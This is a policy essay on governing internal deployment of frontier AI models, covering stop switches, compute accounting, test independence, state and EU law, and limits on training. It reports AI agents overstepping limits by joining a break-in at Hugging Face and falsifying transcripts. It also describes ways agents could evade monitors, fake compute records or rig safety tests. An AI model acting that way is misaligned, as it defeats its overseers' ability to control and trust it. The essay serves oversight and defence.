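If R reads an off-limits file during the limited trial, the researcher who notices should report it the same day. Even if the file was harmless, the incident is a warning that R might also open a sensitive one.

### The power to stop a model

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI compared public descriptions of internal AI use at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that the researchers found no named person or team responsible for several duties, including keeping the access rules up to date and using the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but the public record does not identify who would withdraw that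 approval.

Someone inside each company may well have these duties, and the researchers acknowledge that they relied on public descriptions. But an outsider can't ask whether the responsible person had enough authority, or did the job properly, without knowing who that person is. Employees may also lose time in an emergency if each assumes that someone else will act.

OpenAI has since assigned part of the job in its August rule, which makes the safety, security and research teams responsible for pausing an activity after a severe alert. That is better than leaving the duty unassigned, although each team could still wait for another to act.

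In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Control Room gives each job an ID when a researcher starts it. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. Staff or a monitoring system can stop a job by cancelling its permission, after which the engine refuses its requests.

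The engine stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid looking them up for every request, so the model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. An outage therefore interrupts research, but an agent that disabled Control Room would also cut itself off.

The stop order can still come late. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says its monitor took no more than 15 minutes to detect the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. A person began to review the case three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. This roughly matches the timing in California's complaint. If people spent most of the delay deciding what to do, a 35-second switch would have made little difference.

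The company could let any on-call security engineer suspend model R, but allow only the reviewers who approved the trial to restore it. A false alarm would then interrupt work for a while, but a tired engineer could not restart R under pressure from a research team. When the company withdraws R, it should also put R's unreviewed code on hold, because that code can keep running after R has stopped.

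### Extra rules for automated AI research

Once R is in wide internal use, its users will want it to help build its successor. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers, called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. OpenAI took a similar position in September 2026, writing that fully autonomous self-improvement should not go ahead "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

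Requiring approval is much easier than making it meaningful. Suppose R writes a 300-page plan for a training run, and a manager reads R's one-page summary and clicks "approve". The manager has formally authorised the run, but knows only what R put in the summary. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the important details, not just have a record of them. They also say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

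For R, approval could require two researchers to explain, without R's help, where the training data came from, what has changed since the last run and how they would recognise a failure. They should also repeat some of the experiments that R used to justify the plan. This would take days, so the company couldn't do it for every small experiment. It could approve large runs individually and give R a weekly budget of computing power for the rest. The budget has to cover all the small runs together, because otherwise R could divide a large run into a thousand runs that are each too small to need individual approval.

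#### Accounting for computing power

Clymer and colleagues worry that agents could use the company's computers for an "unauthorized internal deployment", in which the agents do their own research. They might look for ways around the monitors or make copies of themselves. To detect this, the company can compare what its machines did with what its staff approved.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. Approved jobs account for 236,000 and idle chips for 3,000. The remaining 1,000 chip-hours are only 0.4% of the total, but they could keep about 42 chips running 24 hours a day. The cause could be a faulty meter, a researcher who forgot to register a job, or an unapproved model, so someone should investigate.

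The measurements shouldn't come from software that the agents can alter. Clymer and colleagues compare the danger to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. An agent that had compromised a server could make it report that busy chips were idle. Independent measurements of electricity use would make this harder, since busy chips use more power.

Control Room could provide part of such an accounting system, because every research job that uses model output needs an ID. But it controls inference, while pre-training consists largely of other computation that the company would have to track separately. An approved ID also does not prove that an agent is using the job for its stated purpose, so someone would still have to examine a sample of the approved work.

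#### Keeping the tests independent

If R helps build its successor, it shouldn't also control the tests used to decide whether the successor is safe. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent might falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when the company uses it to judge another model.

The company can reduce this risk by having a separate team write the final tests before training starts and store them where R can't read them. R could still write practice tests for everyday use. For the final judgement, the team could use people, an older model or a model from another company. An older model may be worse at spotting subtle problems, so the team could use several judges and look closely at cases where they disagree.

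It should also check that the tests work. The team could plant 50 known flaws in copies of an older model and count how many the tests find. Finding 45 would be encouraging for flaws of those kinds, but it would reveal little about kinds that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI's auditing agents help with those other kinds because they change the task and try again in response to what a model does. But if the agents were copies of R, their judgement of R's successor wouldn't be independent.

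### Whether strict limits hide failures

A developer could object that these restrictions make it harder to learn how a model behaves. Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model revealed a persistence that existing tests had missed. If the company had limited the model to a short trial with small tasks, it might have discovered this much later, perhaps after release.

There is other evidence that tests are a poor substitute for real work. OpenAI found that models which often reason about whether they are in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a company that trusted the tests alone might have restricted those models unnecessarily. (The tests were still useful for comparison, since models that did better in them tended to do better in real use too.)

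But most of this information doesn't require thousands of users. In R's limited trial, 20 employees give it 10,000 tasks over ten days, and the wider trial adds another 100,000. The table shows the chance that each kind of failure happens at least once, if R behaves the same way throughout and each task carries the same risk.

| How often R fails | Chance of a failure in the limited trial | Chance by the end of both trials | Average failures per day in wide use |
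|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| Once in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| Once in 100,000 | 10% | 67% | 1 |
| Once in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks would occur about once a day in the limited trial. If the company skipped the trials, it would occur about 100 times on the first day of wide use. The company would learn about the problem from the first few cases, and most of the others would only add damage. The objection is stronger for very rare failures, which the trials will probably miss. The company will still need its records and its power to withdraw R after the trials.

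The trials delay wide use by four weeks, about a sixth of the interval between models if it is six months, or a third if it is three. But they let the company find nearly all of the common failures while R has little access to anything important.

The choice of limits also affects what a trial reveals. The long-horizon model's main fault was persistence, which a trial with half-hour sessions would have hidden. The company can let R work for days but give it only a copy of the code. If R tries to open a forbidden file, the system can block the attempt and record it for the reviewers. OpenAI points out that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next. Where that matters, the company can let the model continue in a simulation.

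Some problems appear only when many agents run at once. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, but the 1,200 on the message board before the Hugging Face attack could form 719,400. The company would learn little from a small trial about how a large group would behave, so it should test large groups in a sandbox before allowing them anywhere else. Internal trials are also an imperfect guide to public use, because OpenAI's employees mostly give models the kind of work that its researchers do.

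The objection is therefore a good argument against keeping a model in a small trial indefinitely, but a weak one against increasing access in steps. If R does well in both trials, the company can let all 2,000 employees use it without giving R access to training jobs. That access should have its own review, because neither trial tested what R would do with it.

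## What laws and agreements require before release

None of the American state laws on frontier AI would require a company to put model R through those trials. They require a large developer to publish and follow a plan that covers the risks of internal use, but the developer decides whether the plan includes trials.

Three states have passed such laws: California (SB 53, signed in September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets more detailed duties for companies that sign it. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights.

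In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have controlled training directly. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group to develop a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that followed relies mainly on disclosure.

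### Who has to comply, and with what

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for RL, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold partway through RL.

Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the law's threshold. But the duties about internal use apply only to large developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up below that revenue could train a very capable model and use it internally without having to send the state a risk summary.

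| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | US Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same, with a link to New York | Same as California | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Developing advanced AI for interstate or foreign commerce |
| Training | Plan must cover security of unreleased weights | Same, plus a filing before development | Same, plus a filing before development | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Developer supplies code, data and weights on request |
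| Internal use | Plan must cover its risks | Same | Same | Probably covered once the model is part of a working system | Duty to take part, but no enforcement mechanism |
| Reports | Confidential risk summaries, normally quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework; serious incidents at any stage | Material on request |
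| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, of compliance | Relies mainly on the provider's own reports | Government evaluation |
| Power to stop an unreleased model | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Provider applies its own risk criteria | Could block release, but not internal use |
| Date of effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Not law; introduced September 2025 |

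The New York details come from the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details of Illinois filings and reports come from an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act and may differ from it in places.

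All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but giving it to outside evaluators for testing doesn't count. A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, so it could use one internally for years without publishing a report.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It doesn't describe the model, and the state doesn't judge whether training would be safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

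### Following a plan and meeting a safety standard

SB 53 requires each large developer to have a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include identifying dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights and managing the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must follow its plan. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

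The law makes a published promise enforceable but doesn't require the promise to be a good one. Suppose company A's plan requires 500 alignment tests before employees use a new model, while company B promises only to "consider internal risks as appropriate". If A lets employees start after 450 tests, it has broken its plan and could face a penalty. B has arguably complied even if it runs no tests and a manager considers the risks for only ten minutes. A lawyer advising either company would therefore have a reason to recommend vague promises.

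Thomas Woodside, co-founder of Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in the laws requires safety practices "to meet any minimum bar for quality". New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's because the plan must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. That requirement could expose B's vagueness, but it wouldn't oblige B to run a test.

Illinois adds an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's provisions on frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a possible next phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose. In the example, an auditor would probably discover that A had skipped 50 tests, but could give B a clean report.

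Even so, the audit would help outsiders learn who can pause a model, which the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found is often missing from public documents. Under the engrossed bill, auditors must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has made senior people responsible for carrying out the plan and given them enough authority to do so. The auditors would also get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, and the company would have to publish their report with redactions.

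The engrossed bill bars an audit firm and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor. It isn't clear whether a joint business group, such as the one Anthropic has with Accenture, would count as a financial interest.

According to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of California's law also included annual compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

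An annual audit is too slow to control training or internal use. If a company skips a review in February and the auditors find out in December, employees may have used the model for ten months and moved on to its successor. The threat of an audit may still discourage the company from skipping the review.

The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the standard largely to the company. Signatories may define their own levels of risk and criteria for accepting it (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The proposed federal act would go further by making compliance with a government evaluation programme a condition of release. But it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the condition wouldn't apply to internal use.

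### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, the federal proposal, and the California and New York laws. They found three gaps in how these measures cover internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that reflect only one point in time, and regulators' lack of information. They did not consider SB 315, which became law six months later.

SB 53 requires a developer's plan to describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so the scope of this requirement is unclear. New York and Illinois use the same word without defining it.

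When a company must carry out the review in its plan depends on how it defines extensive use. Model R went from 20 users to 200 and then to 2,000, and a company could plausibly treat only the last step as extensive use. It could also look at what R does instead of how many people use it, and decide that a single researcher who lets R launch training jobs is using it extensively. If the company counts only the last step, R could help build its successor before the company has to do the review.

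Kwon and Casper describe two ways to set the threshold at which rules apply. A regulator could base it on how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives the model access to sensitive systems. This would match the danger more closely, but officials would depend on the company to report those uses. The regulator could instead set a numerical threshold, such as a total amount of inference computation, which is easier to check.

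Suppose the limit were 50,000 tasks. R would complete 10,000 in the limited trial and reach the limit on the fourth day of the wider one. The company would have to do its review by then, whatever it called the trial. But a task that started a training run would count the same as a request to fix a typo. A law could set a numerical limit for ordinary use and also require a review before a model gets access to training jobs.

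In Europe, the uncertainty comes from how several definitions fit together. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and to AI systems (models combined with tools and other software) when a company puts them into service for its own use. Under an explanatory recital, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most models that companies put to practical use internally, because companies normally connect them to tools.

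The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to speed up development of its commercial models shouldn't qualify, but they consider the key boundaries untested. Their reading also concerns use inside the EU, so a model that only American employees use could still fall outside the Act.

### Changes between assessments

A company can change an internal model every day without preparing a new version for customers, so an assessment can soon be out of date. The company can train the model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, or make copies for different jobs.

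SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but lets the company choose the rule. A company could promise a new assessment whenever a single change raises the model's score on a hacking test by at least five points. Ten changes that each add four points would then raise the score from 30 to 70 without triggering an assessment. The law doesn't require the company to compare each version with the last one assessed. That comparison would close the loophole, because the second change would bring the total increase to eight points.

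The state laws also call for summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. A company can choose a different schedule, but it needs the state's agreement in New York and only has to notify the state in California. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, so a model could go from its first internal use to release between two summaries.

The European Code of Practice ties risk reviews more to events. Giving a model more computing power or tools can require the company to reassess the model's risks. However, the company must update its report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety justification no longer holds, and it makes that judgement itself.

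Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models that the European rules cover. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but it could leave the report uncorrected while OpenAI is using the old model to help finish the new one.

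### What regulators can't see

Before release, there are no customers to find faults, so regulators depend almost entirely on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit detailed plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test drugs on people.

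The proposed federal act would let officials demand a model's weights, which none of the states can do. But this lack of information could keep them from using that power, because they would first have to know which company to ask, and purely internal systems give no public sign that they exist. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out.

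This problem is more serious with a secretive newcomer than with OpenAI or Anthropic, which officials already know about. The registration rules in New York and Illinois help officials identify companies, but officials could still fail to ask about a model that a known company hadn't disclosed.

Companies regularly send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI science adviser reviews them, according to Transformer. If a summary concluded that an internal model posed little risk, the adviser couldn't use SB 53 to demand the test results behind that conclusion. Illinois audits may partly fill this gap, since an auditor can compare a company's claims with its records.

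Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believe the company fired them over their communication with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

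### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer who works on AI policy, wrote that the attack seemingly wouldn't have qualified as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws, only one of which, California's, was in force.

The states have nearly identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

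- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the break-in, which rules out both kinds that require an injury. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They list an autonomous cyberattack as one way such harm could happen, but the damage from the break-in was far below those thresholds.

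That leaves deception, which doesn't require injury. The laws exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. A lawyer could argue that this was deception against the developer.

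It is harder to tell whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, which looks like good evidence that it did. But the actual harm was limited, several models had reduced safeguards, and the laws don't define how large an increase counts as material. Arnold's conclusion, which he qualifies with "seemingly", is therefore plausible but not certain.

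The gap was partly a political choice. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The original RAISE bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, had a broader definition that included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to meet that test.

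If the definition were widened to cover every unauthorised action, a company that runs billions of tasks might send the state thousands of reports about blocked attempts to open a file, and a single adviser could easily miss the serious ones. But a law that requires reports only after an injury can't give early warning of the behaviour that might cause one.

Reporting deadlines matter only when an incident is reportable. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. If the attack had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have run out on 4 August, and a 72-hour limit on 23 July. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, before either deadline. A deadline might have made more difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took much longer to tell the affected agency.

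The state laws wouldn't necessarily have helped Services Australia either, because companies send most incident reports to state officials and not to the victim. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposes a duty to notify victims. A company would have to notify an affected organisation promptly in writing if a model got past its security without permission during development or evaluation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would probably qualify, without anyone having to decide whether they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

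### OpenAI's legal framework and its internal models

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its plan under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Code of Practice. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that result from getting around oversight.

That phrase matters legally because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own plan. The law requires the plan to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's wording mentions only the risk of a model getting around oversight. It may cover a model that disables its monitor, but it is less clear whether it covers an employee who uses an internal model to design a weapon.

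OpenAI's framework includes some protections for unreleased models however they are used, such as encrypting the weights and requiring more than one person to approve access. It also allows OpenAI to approve continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards, but the framework contains no similar promise to stop training.

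OpenAI's rule on halting development of a Critical model is in its *Preparedness Framework*, but the company names a different document as its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI broke the rule, it could argue that it hadn't violated the framework the law requires it to follow. California might reply that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, as the company says. The state could also claim that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 separately prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

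The voluntary policy is stronger than the legal one here. That is understandable, since a company risks less by breaking a promise that a court can't enforce. As a result, OpenAI's most important rule about training may be among the hardest to enforce.

### Bills on auditors and the White House accord

In September 2026 OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on the registration, independence and accountability of AI auditors. Both bills had passed the legislature by 9 September and were on their way to Governor Newsom.

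As Lehane describes them, the bills cover who may assess AI but not when a company must be assessed. They could still make earlier checks easier to introduce. A law requiring an audit before wide internal use would need qualified auditors, and companies would be more willing to show unreleased models to organisations with clear rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI now supports some bills it hadn't previously endorsed, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. It would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. Meanwhile, it wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later write into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

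On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty. It could still bring in auditors before 2028, when Illinois will start requiring them.

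### Starting with transparency

Supporters of the state laws can argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good safety standard for unreleased models. Models can recognise many tests as tests, safety cases can't reliably quantify the risk, and OpenAI has already had to start rewriting its own framework. A law that required particular tests in 2025 might already be forcing companies to run obsolete ones. If companies publish their plans, officials can compare methods before requiring one.

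Hochul raised a related concern, writing that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies can also comply with several states' laws more easily if the rules are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are alike enough to have created a national standard in practice.

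This argument works best for released models. If a company publishes a weak plan or a misleading report, customers can leave, researchers can criticise it and journalists can embarrass it. For internal models, the most useful reports are secret. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies opposed it, according to Transformer. The state still gets summaries of the assessments, but nobody outside government can judge their quality.

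Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone attack the company. But if the public can't use the information, officials need the power to act on it, and SB 53 gives them very little of it. Even if a report described an obviously dangerous project, the adviser could do little more than alert the attorney general, and the governor couldn't order the company to stop.

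The fines are also small. In late changes to SB 53, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. Fines of this size might embarrass a company but would hardly affect its decisions about a model worth billions.

Transparency is therefore a sensible first step in regulating released models, but it is a weak way to regulate internal models unless officials can check what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper suggest giving regulators the underlying test data and access for inspections, while protecting trade secrets. They also mention barring a company from releasing models until it complies with the rules on internal use. This would be a much stronger threat than a fine, but it would do less to deter a company that planned to keep its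 best models to itself.

New York may be able to improve the reports without passing another law. The RAISE Act authorises a new state office to write rules and to consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could, for example, require companies to list the models they use internally and explain what they mean by "extensive" use. The act doesn't clearly allow the office to set a safety standard or stop a training run.

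The state laws could also face challenges from the federal government. Illinois passed its act even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In January 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI litigation task force, and the law firm Alston & Bird warned that challenges to state laws might soon follow. The firm added that companies might object to California's disclosure rules on free-speech grounds, because the rules cover risk assessments and safety plans that businesses traditionally keep internal. The provisions that reveal most about unreleased models may therefore be among the easiest to challenge in court.

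## Proposals for outside limits on training and self-improvement

No official in California, New York or Illinois can stop a training run on the grounds that it looks too dangerous. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would give governments that power, or prepare them to use it. The people behind them include AI company employees, heads of government and Dario Amodei, and they disagree about whether AI development should slow down now, later or not at all.

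Outside limits take four main forms. A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before a large training run. A compute threshold imposes duties on any run above a set amount of computation, while a cap forbids such runs. A limit on automated AI research restricts how companies use models to build other models. In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries stop agreed kinds of work at the same time.

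Most of the 2026 proposals leave out some details, especially the penalty, so the table shows how each limit would most naturally work.

| Limit | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Plan for a run above a set size or expected ability | Regulator | Forecast, safety case, security plan | Fine, loss of the licence |
| Compute threshold or cap | Number of operations | Legislature sets the number, regulator checks it | Records of chips and running time | Fine, ban on using the model |
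| Limit on automated AI research | New model that advances the frontier, or AI doing too much of the research | Regulator | Records of which model did which work | Fine, longer restrictions |
| Coordinated pause | Agreed level of ability, or a serious incident | Governments or companies jointly | Tests and inspections that all sides accept | Sanctions, or the others resume work |

A penalty also has to be larger when violations are harder to detect, and large penalties are hard to get through a legislature. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by finishing a forbidden training run. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $5 billion.

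### Permission before a run

Amodei has moved towards this kind of control. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals would apply earlier in a model's development, requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out tests. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that the authorities could block training if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

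As described, this proposal is closer to a veto than a licence, because the company can go ahead with a run unless the regulator objects, rather than having to wait for approval. If a review takes 50 days, a licence would delay the run by 50 days, while a veto would allow up to 50 days of training that nobody outside the company has approved.

Either way, the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It can inspect the company's security, but it has to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities, and OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't know which abilities its next models will gain. A licence could therefore cover only the first part of a training run, and the company would have to submit test results from a checkpoint to continue.

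Companies could also learn to tailor their risk assessments to what the regulator wants to read. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify them in a way that would stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic has its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* but wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53. He asks who would audit the assessments and what would happen to a company that failed.

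### Thresholds based on computation

A regulator can estimate the computation in a run before it starts. Suppose a company plans to use 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, and the company expects to achieve 40% of that speed on average. The run would use

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above the threshold in the American state laws.

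Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why lawmakers found this kind of rule attractive. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials can see who is preparing one. More computation used to bring fairly predictable improvements, so officials could also estimate how capable the next models would be. The rule also left small companies alone.

Caputo objects that capability can rise without a larger pre-training run. Reinforcement learning can turn the same pre-trained model into a much better agent. A model can also use more computation when it is in use, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation. A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves it some of the work of discovering things for itself.

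The state laws partly close the first of these gaps by counting reinforcement learning towards the total. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also refers to all the computation used for training, although Caputo thinks officials would have to stretch that wording to capture what makes reasoning models capable. Neither the state laws nor the EU threshold counts the computation a model uses after training.

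Here is an invented case in which two similar models fall on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Above the threshold | Yes | No |
| Efficiency of the training method | 1 | 2 |
| Equivalent operations with P's method | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Success on a hacking task, one attempt | 60% | 50% |
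| Success with two attempts | 84% | 75% |

Q's developer found a training method twice as efficient, so Q is nearly as good as P with less than half the computation. If Q succeeds in 50% of attempts, two independent attempts give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5²), which is higher than P's chance in a single attempt. P's owner can also allow a second attempt, so P is still slightly better. But the law covers P because lawmakers considered models of roughly its ability dangerous, and it doesn't cover Q, which has roughly the same ability.

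Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Stix and colleagues use, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and would fall below the EU's threshold soon after. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold to catch the same ability would bring in more and more small developers.

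The EU partly addresses this problem, because the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do. Caputo expects the training compute threshold to matter more in practice, since officials don't have the resources to evaluate every model. He proposes also monitoring other inputs, including data, algorithms and the computation that models use while running.

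Caputo wrote in January 2025, when many people thought that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. OpenAI's recent progress from pre-training suggests otherwise, so a threshold still covers some of the most important runs. It is a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine first, but it is a poor measure of their safety.

A rule could apply to the data centre instead of the training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, had a second trigger for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. That is the capacity of 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, which at full speed could do 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. This trigger would apply whether the owner used the chips for pre-training, RL or a million research agents. A company could avoid it by spreading its work over several smaller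 sites.

### Limits on automated AI research

A threshold on training does not limit how a model is used afterwards, so some proposals restrict its use in building the next one. The most specific is Amodei's proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

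Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait sets a minimum interval between generations, however fast AI becomes at research. Even if training took no time, a company that needed its newest model to build the next one could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by only about 8%. It would be useful mainly in the future that Amodei is worried about, but 26 generations a year would still be far too many for people to study.

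Even if everyone obeys the wait, a company can keep using its previous model for research, so it loses only the new model's improvement over the old one, which may be small. It could also avoid the wait by improving its models in very small steps, unless the regulator compared each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and work on capabilities. If a researcher asks the new model to find out why agents cheat during RL and it succeeds, the next model will be safer, but it will also be better at its tasks because it no longer wastes time on cheating. But the wait is supposed to give the company time to study the dangers, and without the exemption it couldn't use its best model to do so.

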